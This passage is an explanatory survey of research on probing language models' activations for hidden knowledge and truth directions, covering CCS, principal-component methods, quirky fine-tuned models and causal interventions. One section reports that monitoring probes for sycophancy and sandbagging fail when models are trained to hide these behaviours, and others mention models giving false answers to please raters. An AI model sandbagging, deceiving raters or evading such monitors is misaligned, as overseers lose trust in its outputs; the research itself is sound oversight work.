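| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Probe at the last token written | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Probe at the answer itself | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The probe at the answer beat both methods that use only the model's output. But when Orgad and colleagues trained probes on one dataset and tested them on another, the probes rarely did better than the scores of the answer's tokens.

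They then had the model answer each question 30 times and used the probe to choose one of the answers. Accuracy changed little on questions the model usually got right, but rose by 30 to 40 points on some kinds of question where wrong answers were at least as common as right ones. The model can therefore write the correct answer to these questions, and its activations help identify it, but its usual way of choosing words often produces a different one.

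Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, proposed a definition that puts the probe and the model on the same scale. They collect many correct and incorrect answers to a question and give each one a score. The model's knowledge of the fact, as measured by that score, is

K = (correct–incorrect pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all correct–incorrect pairs).

The score can be external, using only the model's output probabilities, or internal, such as a probe's reading. A model has "hidden knowledge" if an internal score gives a higher K than every external one.

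Gekhman and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers and added the correct one if it was missing. One of the questions was which company makes the Volvo B58, which is a bus, although B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. These are the scores from Gemma 2 9B:

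| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probability of calling it true | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| K | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

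The probe ranked all eight pairs correctly, but with a threshold of 0.5 it would have classified every answer as false, including the correct ones.

The probe had a higher K than the best external score in all 12 combinations of model and question type. The relative difference averaged 40%, ranging by model from 14% for Llama-3-8B to 57% for Gemma 2 9B. The best external score was always the probability that the model calls the answer true, and using it narrowed the gap considerably in Llama. Comparing a probe with the probability of writing the answer, as Armstrong and colleagues did, can therefore exaggerate how much knowledge is hidden.

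For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never wrote it in 1,000 attempts. Luck may explain some of these cases, because with only four wrong candidates, a random ranking would put the right answer first one time in five.

The practical benefit was small. Letting the probe choose among the 1,000 answers raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%, while choosing the most frequent answer gave 22.0%. When the researchers added the correct answer to lists that lacked it, the probe's choice was right 32.0% of the time. Most of the potential gain was lost because the model had not produced the correct answer in its 1,000 attempts.

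Larger models may have a similar problem. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) estimates that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encode 95% to 98% of the facts tested, but fail to recall 26% to 34% directly. When the models reason before answering, the failures drop to 11% or 12%. This estimate can't rest on probing, because the two models' activations aren't public. But it also suggests that much of what looks like missing knowledge is a failure of recall.

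### A misplaced threshold

A model's yes-or-no answers can be useless even when its output probabilities are informative. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked Qwen3-0.6B whether a conclusion followed from a list of premises. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and a single change made each of the others invalid. The model answered "YES" every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50%, but a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.964 on arguments with a structure it had not been trained on.

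This looks like a case of hidden knowledge, but most of the information had reached the output. The model's choice depends on the difference between its scores for the two words:

m = score(YES) − score(NO)

If m is positive, the answer is "YES". Without any training, m had an AUROC of 0.887, so valid conclusions usually got a higher value than invalid ones. But both groups were above zero, by 4.6 standard deviations on average. When Villuri and colleagues moved the threshold from zero, accuracy rose to 81.0%. Putting four solved examples in the prompt had almost the same effect, bringing the average of m close to zero and accuracy to 81.4%.

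The probe's lead over m was 0.076 in this small model, 0.010 in the version with 4 billion parameters and 0.008 in the one with 8 billion. Of the 8-billion-parameter model's 1,200 written answers, 113 contained neither "YES" nor "NO". According to Villuri and colleagues, most of what earlier papers call hidden knowledge can be found in the output scores without looking inside the model, while a small remainder requires the activations.

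They tested only models with up to 8 billion parameters on artificial tasks, and larger gaps appear elsewhere in small models. One task in *When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026) was to find texts with parallel rhetorical structures. A probe on LLaMA-3.2-1B-Instruct scored 0.93 out of 1, but the same model scored 0.18 when asked directly. GPT-5.2 scored 0.90 when asked directly. There was no gap on analogies between stories, where probes and direct questions to open models both scored about 0.35.

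### A large gap on causal questions

In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) found a gap between probe accuracy and answer accuracy that doesn't shrink as models get larger. They gave models descriptions of a world that contradicts common sense, such as one where smoking prevents lung cancer, followed by a yes-or-no question about cause and effect. On 80 such questions, probes trained on commonsense questions were right at least 96.9% of the time in all eight models, which had 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The models' own answers were right 35% to 52.5% of the time.

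The gap depends heavily on how the question is asked. In one comparison, Qwen2.5-7B scored 26.3% when it had to answer "Yes" or "No" and 98.8% when it chose between two arrows labeled A and B, one for each direction of causation. The model could therefore express the information, but not in the yes-or-no format. Correcting its yes-or-no probabilities did little, unlike in Villuri and colleagues' experiment. Letters don't always work better, though. When Villuri and colleagues replaced "YES" and "NO" with "B" and "A", the 4-billion-parameter model ranked the conclusions almost perfectly backwards in one version of the prompt.

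Ding and Zhang also warn that the correct answer was partly tied to the form of the question, which a probe could exploit. Their stricter tests with Qwen2.5-14B separated direct causes from common causes and mere correlations. The gap disappeared in these tests because the probe and the model were both right every time. When they trained a probe on one wording and tested it on others, its accuracy averaged only 67%.

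Shifting the activation along a single causal direction changed accuracy by at most 2.5 points. Replacing the whole activation with one from a similar commonsense question corrected 57% of Qwen2.5-7B's wrong answers. So replacing the whole activation can change the answer, but there is little evidence that shifting it along the one direction can.

### Difficulty and telltale text

A probe can also predict errors without any information about the answer. In Orgad and colleagues' trivia test, the probe at the end of the question reached 0.76 before the model began its answer. It may have detected only that some questions are harder than others.

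Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tested this by predicting a model's errors from its own activations and from another model's. If a model has private information about whether it will be right, the probe on its own activations should do better. Across whole datasets it had little or no advantage, partly because the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of math problems. On questions that only one model got right, the advantage was about 5% for factual questions and zero for math.

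Even a private signal may indicate only that the model doesn't have the answer. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) looked for facts that models have but don't state, in models as large as gpt-oss-120B, and found very few. Of the facts classed as unknown, at most 0.21% appeared in a hedged answer. A probe could detect from the activations that these facts were unknown, although the model never produced the correct answer.

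Visible features of a model's text may be enough to show whether its answer is correct. When Villuri and colleagues had models write out a conclusion instead of judging one, ten such features, including length and completeness, predicted correctness better than a probe did (0.947 against 0.818 for the 4-billion-parameter model). The models mostly failed by writing fragments, which a reader can spot without a probe.

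Probes that monitor models for bad behavior have the same weakness. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* covers probes for bias, sycophancy and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). The prompt or the model's written reasoning often mentions the behavior, and when the researchers removed those passages, the probes' AUROC fell by 8 to 38 points. They also trained models to behave in these ways without mentioning it. On these models, the AUROC fell from 0.74 to 0.58 for bias and from 0.89 to 0.51 for sandbagging.

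Some probes work even when the wording offers almost no clues. Villuri and colleagues made some of their invalid conclusions by swapping who did what to whom, which leaves nearly the same words in a different order. A probe given only the conclusion barely separated these from the valid ones (AUROC 0.592). With the premises included, the AUROC was 0.915, so the activations must have encoded something about how the conclusion relates to the premises.

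## Finding truth directions without labels

A truth probe trained on labeled examples depends on people who know the answers. Some labels are wrong, and for some questions nobody can supply one. The probe may also learn to predict what the labelers believe, which matches the truth wherever they are right. Burns and colleagues point out that the model's own answers can't replace labels, because a model trained to imitate people may repeat their mistakes, and one trained to please human raters may give false answers that the raters can't detect. In a companion post, *How "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" Fits* (2022), Burns suggests that unsupervised methods might recover knowledge that a model has and people lack.

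### Where labels can still enter

Vicidomini distinguishes three steps where a method can use supervision: building the pairs of texts, fitting a direction to their activations, and deciding which end of the direction means "true".

Answering a yes-or-no question both ways produces a pair of statements without requiring anyone to know the answer, because one of the two must be right. Writing a pair such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet" requires knowing something about the Sun. Burns and colleagues mostly used pairs that didn't require such knowledge, but they still relied on labels in places. For texts on 14 topics, they offered the correct topic and a random wrong one. They also balanced their datasets so that both answers were correct equally often.

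Contrast-consistent search (CCS) fits its direction without labels, but it doesn't determine which side of the direction means true. Burns and colleagues scored both options on the test questions and reported the higher accuracy. They also describe how the model could, in principle, be used to identify the true side. If the probe puts two statements in opposite groups, exactly one should be true, so joining them with "and" makes a false sentence. The group the probe puts that sentence in is the false one. This requires a direction that also works on sentences joined by "and".

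### How CCS works

For a question such as "Are cats mammals?", let x⁺ be the text that ends in "Yes" and x⁻ the one that ends in "No". CCS uses the activation at the last token of each, written φ(x⁺) and φ(x⁻).

The most obvious difference between the texts is their last word. A probe that gave 1 to every text ending in "Yes" and 0 to every text ending in "No" would be perfectly consistent and completely useless. Burns and colleagues therefore center the two sides separately:

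φ̃(x⁺) = φ(x⁺) − μ⁺ and φ̃(x⁻) = φ(x⁻) − μ⁻,

where μ⁺ is the mean activation of all the "Yes" texts and μ⁻ that of all the "No" texts. If the word "Yes" adds the same vector to every text, this step removes it. The step assumes that "Yes" is correct for some questions and wrong for others. If it were always correct, μ⁺ would contain the truth feature too, and subtracting it would remove what the method is looking for.

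The probe turns each centered activation into a probability, p = σ(θ · φ̃ + b). Training looks for the θ and b that minimize the average over all pairs of

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second, the confidence loss, is small when the probe assigns at least one of the texts a probability near 0.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
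|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A probe that always outputs 0.5 is perfectly consistent, so only the confidence loss penalizes it. With the confidence loss alone, a probe could output 0 for every text and have zero loss. When the two losses are added, the best constant output is 0.4, which gives a loss of 0.20.

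To answer a question, the probe averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. If p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2, the average is (0.9 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.85, so the answer is "Yes". Training can produce different probes depending on the random starting weights, so Burns and colleagues trained it ten times and kept the probe with the lowest loss.

### The original results

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics, story endings and common-sense questions. They compared CCS with logistic regression trained on labels and with the models' own answers, using a decision threshold set so that each model chose both answers equally often. The table gives average accuracy. The third column is for a simpler method that uses the first principal component of the pair differences.

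| Model | Own answers | CCS | First component | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3% | 62.1% | 65.7% | 79.8% |
| DeBERTa | 76.3% | 78.5% | 77.0% | 86.1% |
| GPT-J | 56.0% | 61.7% | 60.8% | 78.1% |
| T5 | 58.8% | 71.5% | 68.3% | 84.6% |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4% | 82.1% | 78.8% | 89.8% |
| Average | 67.2% | 71.2% | 70.1% | 83.7% |

The average leaves out the sixth model, T0, because its developers trained it on nine of the ten datasets. T0's own answers were right 90.5% of the time, and CCS reached 77.6%.

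CCS was 4 points more accurate than the models' answers on average, and most of that gain came from T5. It was 12.5 points less accurate than logistic regression, so the activations contained much more information about the answers than CCS found. Its accuracy depended less on the wording of the prompt, with a standard deviation across prompts of 3.2 points, compared with 6.1 for the models' answers. A CCS probe fitted on one dataset often worked about as well on the others.

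Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with absurd answers, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. Most models were unaffected. UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on its activations rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. Correct answers at the start of the prompt had a similar effect, so UnifiedQA's drop may be due more to the unusual format than to the false content, even though the results look like those of a model that outputs something false while representing the truth.

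### The first principal component of the differences

The simpler method takes the difference d between the two centered activations in each pair and finds the direction along which these differences vary most. Formally, it chooses the vector u of length 1 that maximizes

Σ (u · d)².

This uses no labels because swapping the two texts in any number of pairs leaves u unchanged, which Vicidomini states as a lemma. Each swap turns d into −d, so a reading of 3 becomes −3, and both contribute 9 to the sum. The argument assumes that nobody subtracts the average difference after the swap, since swapping changes that average.

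The first component was only about one point less accurate than CCS on average, although it has no term for consistent probabilities. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, explain why the methods are so similar. Let a and b be the readings of the two texts in a pair along u. Then

Σ (a − b)² = Σ a² + Σ b² − 2 Σ ab.

The first two terms on the right are large when readings are far from zero, which is roughly what the confidence loss rewards. The last term adds to the total when a and b have opposite signs, as the consistency loss requires. Contrast pairs and centering may therefore account for most of the performance of both methods.

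One direction is enough to separate true from false statements in some datasets but not in others. On 45 pairs of well-known facts, Vicidomini's version of the method had an AUROC of 0.938 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with 0.989 for a supervised probe. On a mixture of pairs from CounterFact and TruthfulQA, the scores were 0.638 and 0.841, respectively. When the pairs included negated statements, the first component, which captures the largest difference in the dataset, lay almost exactly along the polarity-sensitive direction (cosine 0.959) rather than the general truth direction (0.157).

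### A planted word that satisfies the loss

The case for CCS was that few features besides truth would be consistent in this way. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can be. Take a property h that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, and define a probe by

p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h.

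The consistency loss is (h − (1 − (1 − h)))² = 0. The confidence loss is also 0, because either h or 1 − h is 0. The probe therefore has the lowest possible loss, but it answers "Yes" whenever h is 1, regardless of the question.

Farquhar and colleagues made this concrete with film reviews. Each pair of texts contained the same review and described its sentiment as "positive" in one text and "negative" in the other. They added "Banana" to the end of both texts for a random half of the reviews, and "Shed" for the other half. The following probe has zero loss without using the review at all:

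| Last words of the text | Probe output |
|---|---|
| positive. Banana | 1 |
| negative. Banana | 0 |
| positive. Shed | 0 |
| negative. Shed | 1 |

A second theorem covers imperfect probes. For this proof, Farquhar and colleagues first made the confidence loss symmetric, so that it rewards outputs near 1 as much as outputs near 0. Replacing each of the two outputs, p, with 1 − p on any set of questions then reverses the answers to those questions and leaves the loss unchanged.

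The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that a linear probe can express them or that training would find them. The outputs in the table are an exclusive-or of the sentiment word and the planted word, which no weighted sum of those two features can compute. The same is true of computing the color of an Othello disc from its owner and the player to move. A linear probe can therefore produce these outputs only if the model's activations already contain some trace of the combination.

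Laurito and colleagues show how centering can leave such a trace. Suppose the gap between the "positive" text and the "negative" text along one coordinate is 5 when they end in "Banana" and 3 when they end in "Shed". Subtracting the average gap of 4 leaves 1 for every "Banana" pair and −1 for every "Shed" pair. If this remainder is larger than the differences due to the review's sentiment, an unsupervised method will find the planted word.

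### Words and opinions that distract the methods

Farquhar and colleagues found this in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. After they added "Banana" or "Shed" to the reviews, CCS, the first component and a clustering method all predicted the reviews' sentiment no better than chance. The first component and the clusters mostly separated reviews containing "Banana" from those containing "Shed". CCS's results depended on its random starting weights, and many of the 50 runs predicted the added word with 100% accuracy. Logistic regression with labels still classified the reviews well, so the sentiment remained decodable. The effect was weaker in a version of T5 trained to follow instructions. In Chinchilla, the first component still found the right answer when the task was to identify a text's topic.

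Real datasets rarely contain random words of this kind, so Farquhar and colleagues next inserted the opinion of a character called Alice. The prompt described her as an expert whom everyone copies, then gave her a randomly chosen opinion that the review was positive or negative. The unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues note that the direction might only register whether the opinion and the answer use the same word, which is a simpler explanation than the model representing what Alice believes.

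In a third experiment, the prompt did not state Alice's opinion directly. Its examples explained that she opposes capitalism and always gives the wrong answer when a text is about a company. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS runs predicted Alice's wrong answer, but they stayed accurate on other topics. The first component and the clusters still gave mostly correct answers.

Ordinary changes to the prompt also affected the results. On TruthfulQA, the methods did better in Chinchilla when the prompt included an instruction to interpret each question literally and avoid common myths. Without labels, a researcher has no principled way to know which wording gives the direction that best tracks truth.

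Burns had suggested that a model would have only a few truth-like features, so people could examine each one and work out which represented the model's own beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that there are so few. Predicting internet text requires some grasp of what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and any of these sets of beliefs could be as consistent as the truth.

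### A lucky sign and twenty directions

*What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (Roger, 2023) repeated the original experiments on UnifiedQA and GPT-J, using only datasets that a supervised probe could classify with at least 90% accuracy. One CCS probe trained on all these datasets did about as well as separate probes for each dataset, which supports the view that CCS finds something the datasets share.

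The comparison with chance was less favorable to CCS. Roger tested untrained probes with random weights, choosing the better of the two signs as Burns and colleagues had done. These probes averaged 75% accuracy on some easy datasets. A random direction overlaps slightly with the truth direction, which can be enough to separate true texts from false ones when they differ a lot. Burns replied that CCS still reached about 95% accuracy in the same settings, with about a fifth as many errors.

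Roger then looked for alternatives to the direction that CCS had found. He repeated the search for 20 rounds, each time requiring the new direction to be perpendicular to all the earlier ones. Accuracy fell only slightly. On UnifiedQA, removing the first direction lowered it from 92% to 91%. But when Roger removed the difference in means between true and false texts, accuracy dropped to about 50% for both CCS and supervised probes.

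A two-dimensional example reconciles these results. If true texts lie at (1, 1) and false ones at (−1, −1), then (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular directions that both classify every text correctly. Removing the first leaves the second intact, but removing (1, 1) leaves no direction that separates true texts from false ones. The 20 directions could therefore each capture part of the same feature. Burns similarly replied that what matters is whether the directions sort the texts into the same groups.

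CCS probes also did not always meet their training objective, which is for the probabilities of a question's two answers to sum to 1 and for one of them to be close to 0. On new questions, their loss was sometimes above 0.20, which is worse than the loss of a probe that always outputs 0.4. Many probes gave both answers a very high probability or both a very low one. Their final classifications could still be correct. For example, outputs of 0.99 for "Yes" and 0.90 for "No" contradict each other, but their combined score is (0.99 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.545, which counts as "Yes". High accuracy therefore doesn't show that a probe's outputs behave like probabilities.

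In GPT-J, probes on the last layer sometimes became less accurate when Roger added a remark such as "That's right!" after the answer. Probes eight layers earlier were less affected, perhaps because the last layer mainly holds what the model needs to predict the next token.

### Models that err when Bob asks

Testing whether a method detects a model's internal knowledge rather than its output requires a model in which the two differ in a known way. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built such models in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 12 datasets to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic mistakes when it contained Bob. In addition problems, for example, the models learned to accept an answer for Bob if its first digit was one too high.

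They fitted probes on easy questions in Alice's prompts and tested them on hard questions in Bob's. The score was the share of a gap that the probe recovered:

(AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The floor is the AUROC of a probe trained to predict Bob's answers, and the ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained on the correct answers in Alice's prompts. The floor averaged 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87. The last column below shows each score converted back to an approximate AUROC.

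| Method | Fitted on | Gap recovered | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on pairs | Alice, easy | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| CCS | Alice, easy | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| First component | Alice, easy | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| First component | All prompts | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| CCS | All prompts | 0.15 | 0.58 |

The unsupervised methods recovered about half of the gap when Mallen and colleagues fitted them only on prompts where the model was truthful, but selecting those prompts is itself a kind of supervision. The methods did much worse in the last two rows, even though Mallen and colleagues used the correct answers to choose the sign. Those rows are closer to the intended use, in which nobody knows when the model is truthful.

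A probe trained with correct labels on Bob's own prompts recovered 98% of the gap, so the information was present. A plausible explanation for the drop is that mixing the two characters makes the prompts differ greatly in ways unrelated to truth.

### Normalizing by cluster

Laurito and colleagues try to remove such differences before fitting the probe. They average the two activations in each pair, group similar averages into clusters, and center the "Yes" and "No" texts separately within each cluster. In the example with gaps of 5 and 3, the pairs ending in "Banana" would form one cluster and those ending in "Shed" another. Subtracting each cluster's gap leaves 0 for both, so the planted word no longer distinguishes the pairs.

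Clustering on each pair's average preserves the truth feature. Each pair contains one true text and one false one, so truth should cancel out in the average and not affect which cluster the pair joins.

| Film reviews, Mistral-7B | CCS | CCS with clusters | First component | First component with clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted words | 53% | 77% | 51% | 81% |
| Alice's opinion | 56% | 77% | 68% | 69% |

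The repair helped a lot against planted words. It also helped CCS against Alice's opinion, but there it hardly changed the first component. Logistic regression with labels scored 94% and 85% in the two cases, so the repaired probes still missed some of the information about truth in the model's activations.

Laurito and colleagues generally found that distractions had weaker effects than Farquhar and colleagues had reported. In Mistral-7B, most ordinary CCS probes were at chance on sentiment once Alice had given her opinion, but only a few predicted her opinion. The anti-capitalist experiment failed to replicate in three models. The sensitivity to wording did replicate. With or without clustering, the first component scored 66% on a set of tricky claims under a plain prompt and 79% when the prompt asked for literal answers. Clustering removes unrelated features, but it can't separate what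 a model represents as true from what it represents a character as believing.

### CCS as an eigenvalue problem

Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, tested each term of the CCS loss separately. In Llama-2-7B, CCS classified statements about cities with 99% accuracy using the full loss, 98% using only the confidence loss, and 70% using only the consistency loss. The confidence loss is usually explained as ruling out constant answers of 0.5. When Schouten and Bloem ruled those out in other ways, accuracy with only the consistency loss was still just 58% to 74% across five datasets.

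Schouten and Bloem found that the confidence loss pulls the probe towards directions along which activations vary a lot. Without it, the probe can settle on a direction along which activations barely vary. All outputs are then close to 0.5, so each pair trivially sums to about 1. Schouten and Bloem conclude that the sum of the two readings in a pair should be small relative to how much readings vary along the probe's direction.

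In one version of their method, this means making Σ ab as negative as possible, where a and b are the two readings in a pair. This version keeps only the last term of the formula for the first principal component. The table compares three pairs of readings.

| Readings a and b | a + b | (a − b)² | ab |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and −2 | 0 | 16 | −4 |
| 0.1 and −0.1 | 0 | 0.04 | −0.01 |
| 6 and 0 | 6 | 36 | 0 |

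A truth direction should give readings like those in the top row. The consistency loss alone is nearly the same for those readings as for the tiny ones below them, and the principal component method ranks the lopsided readings at the bottom above the top row. The product ab ranks the top row above both.

If the matrices A and B hold the centered activations of the two sides, the best direction u is a solution of

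(AᵀB + BᵀA) u = λu,

namely the one with the most negative eigenvalue λ. A computer can solve this exactly, with no random starting weights. At the full stop after statements about cities, the first component was right 51% of the time and the new method 99%. CCS did equally well there. On datasets where CCS varied from run to run, the new method landed somewhere between its best and worst runs.

The other eigenvalues can show whether the two sides of the pairs differ in more than one feature. If they differ in only one, one eigenvalue should stand out. In COPA, a dataset of questions about the more likely cause or effect of an event, two did. The strongest direction separated pleasant events from unpleasant ones, such as guests being gracious or going hungry. It predicted the right answer only 53% of the time, while the second direction reached 70%. A researcher still has to look at the examples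 to tell which feature is truth.

### Three challenges and two hopes

Most of these tests use one distraction at a time in otherwise convenient datasets. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, built harder ones, mostly for Llama 3.1 with 8 or 70 billion parameters. They tested CCS, principal components, prompting methods, and a supervised probe trained on easy number comparisons in the hope that it would carry over to harder tasks.

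Methods that search for a truth direction without labels may find another prominent feature instead. In one test, models had to choose the correct solution to a math problem from two options. When the prompt said that a professor agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random, most methods lost over 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation in one solution usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. Cluster normalization did not noticeably reduce the loss caused by the professor's opinion.

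Another test used political statements labeled for both accuracy and political leaning. With prompts about whether a statement was accurate, nearly every method still sorted the statements more by leaning than by accuracy.

**Unbalanced training data.** Someone looking for malicious code will have mostly harmless examples, which undermines the assumption behind centering. Canavan and colleagues used sequences of ten computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran malware. When 99% or all of the training sequences were safe, no method that relied on them exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. The imbalance couldn't affect the probe trained on number comparisons, which doesn't use these sequences. That probe scored 0.87 in the larger model but 0.67 in the smaller one.

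Imbalanced training data did not always hurt performance. On math solutions, CCS and the first component got worse, as expected, when every training solution was correct. But when every training solution was wrong, they did as well as with balanced data, or better. Centering should have removed the truth signal in both cases, and Canavan and colleagues call the second result surprising.

**Questions without an answer.** A good method should give middling scores to claims that are neither true nor false. Canavan and colleagues mixed math solutions with political value judgments and measured how much of the variation in scores came from the math:

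½ Var(G) / (½ Var(G) + ½ Var(P) + ¼ (μ_G − μ_P)²).

G and P are the scores on math and politics, and μ_G and μ_P are their means. If both sets of scores have the same mean and variance, the result is 50%. If the political scores have a tenth of the variance of the math scores, it is 91%. Every unsupervised or easy-to-hard method stayed below 60%, including some that ranked the math solutions well, with an AUROC over 0.8. CCS mainly separated the math from the politics.

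The first approach was to fit a probe to both the CCS loss on the hard task and labels on an easy one. An irrelevant feature might satisfy the CCS loss but would be unlikely to fit the easy labels too. The second was to combine 128 or 256 random probes or principal components, in case truth was among them but not the most prominent. Canavan and colleagues weighted these by their agreement with one another or by their performance on the easy task. On the political statements, only these ensembles followed accuracy more than political leaning, but neither approach was reliable across the challenges.

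Even these scores are somewhat inflated, because Canavan and colleagues chose whichever sign gave each fully unsupervised probe the higher AUROC. They warn that a method meant for questions beyond human ability could fail unnoticed, because nobody would have the labels needed to detect the failure.

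## Tests of whether the model uses what a probe reads

A direction can sort true and false statements perfectly, whether or not labels helped to find it, and still play no part in what the model writes. Such a direction is decodable but idle, which can happen in three ways:

- The probe tracks a feature that merely accompanies the intended one in the data.
- The activation holds the information, but no later layer reads it.
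- The fitting procedure puts most of the probe's weight on quiet directions, along which activations barely vary and which the model ignores.

High accuracy on held-out examples from the same source doesn't rule out any of these.

### Information that the task does not need

*Probing the Probing Paradigm* showed in 2020 that probes can read a verb's tense from models even when tense was of no use in their training task, which was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Much of the tense information came from the pretrained GloVe word vectors the models started with. When Ravichander and colleagues started with random vectors instead, the accuracy of the tense probes fell from 75–84% to 60–63%, with chance at 50%. With random vectors, accuracy was about the same whether or not tense was useful for the task.

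They also built an artificial task in which a network had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter. In half of the strings they inserted a "c" at a random later position, where it had no bearing on the answer. A probe still identified the strings containing a "c" with accuracy well above chance. The probe was less accurate on smaller networks, perhaps because these have less room for irrelevant details.

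Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, developed a test for models that already exist. If a model uses a property, erasing that property from its activations should make its predictions worse. They fit a linear probe for the property, remove the probe's directions from every activation, fit another probe to what is left, and repeat until a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common label. Removing one direction v of length 1 changes the activation h to

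h − (v · h) v.

They applied this to the last layer of BERT, a Google language model that predicts a word from the words on both sides. The unedited model was right 94% of the time because, in this test, it could see the word it had to predict.

| Property | Most common label | Probe accuracy | Directions erased | Word prediction after erasing | After erasing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
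| Grammatical relation | 11.4% | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 13.2% | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 31.8% | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 86.1% | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3% | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 58.5% | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could locate the boundaries of phrases, but erasing this information did not harm word prediction. When Elazar and colleagues hid the words to be predicted, as in BERT's training, erasing it lowered accuracy from 57.7% by only 0.8 and 1.5 points. They suggest that an earlier layer has already used the information. Across the six properties, probe accuracy barely correlated with the damage from erasing (0.085), though six is a small sample.

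The random directions are an important control because BERT's activations have only 768 dimensions, so erasing 738 of them leaves almost nothing, whatever they encode. Elazar and colleagues conclude that grammatical relations matter for word prediction, but erasing random directions did nearly as much damage, and exactly as much when the words were hidden. The evidence is much stronger for parts of speech.

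Erasing a property may also remove correlated properties. To check this, Elazar and colleagues gave the erased labels back to the model and retrained its output step. Accuracy recovered to between 93% and 97% for every property except grammatical relations, where it reached only 74%.

### Adding, erasing and swapping

Erasing a direction is one of several ways to test whether the model uses it. In the table, h is the activation, v is a direction of length 1 and h′ is the activation from a different input.

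| Intervention | New activation | What an effect shows | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding | h + αv | Later layers respond to v | The push may be larger than any normal variation |
| Erasing | h − (v · h)v | The output depends on v | Correlated features may disappear too, and a copy elsewhere may hide the dependence |
| Swapping | h + (v · h′ − v · h)v | The other input's value carries its effect with it | The result may combine values that never occur together |
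| Alignment search | The same swap, with v fitted to its effects | Some direction has the intended effect | The search may find a route that the model does not normally use |

Marks and Tegmark, and Li and colleagues, tested their truth directions mainly by adding them to the model's activations, which leaves open whether the model's output normally depends on those directions.

Erasing has a different weakness, which is that the output might change only because the model is reacting to an abnormal input. If true statements give a reading of 10 and false ones a reading of 6, erasing sets both to 0, which no statement produces. A swap would instead put a reading of 10 into the run on a false statement. If the model uses the reading, it should then treat the statement as true. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) also distinguishes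 removing information from modifying it. It describes gradient-based edits, like those that Li and colleagues made to Othello boards, as powerful but harder to control.

All three tests need a direction from somewhere else, usually a probe. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search, which finds one by testing swaps. The researcher first writes down a simple procedure for solving the task, with a named intermediate step such as "are these two items equal?" For each pair of inputs, the procedure gives the output c that should follow if this step took its value from the other input. The search then adjusts v by gradient descent, without changing the model, to minimize

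the average of −log P(c | input, swapped activation).

The score is the share of new swaps that produce the intended output. In small networks, the method found perfect matches for an equality relation and for a relation between the meanings of two words. But the representation of the word relation could be split into parts that identified the individual words. A perfect score therefore shows that the swaps have the intended effect, but the direction's label may still be wrong.

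### A swap that works for the wrong reason

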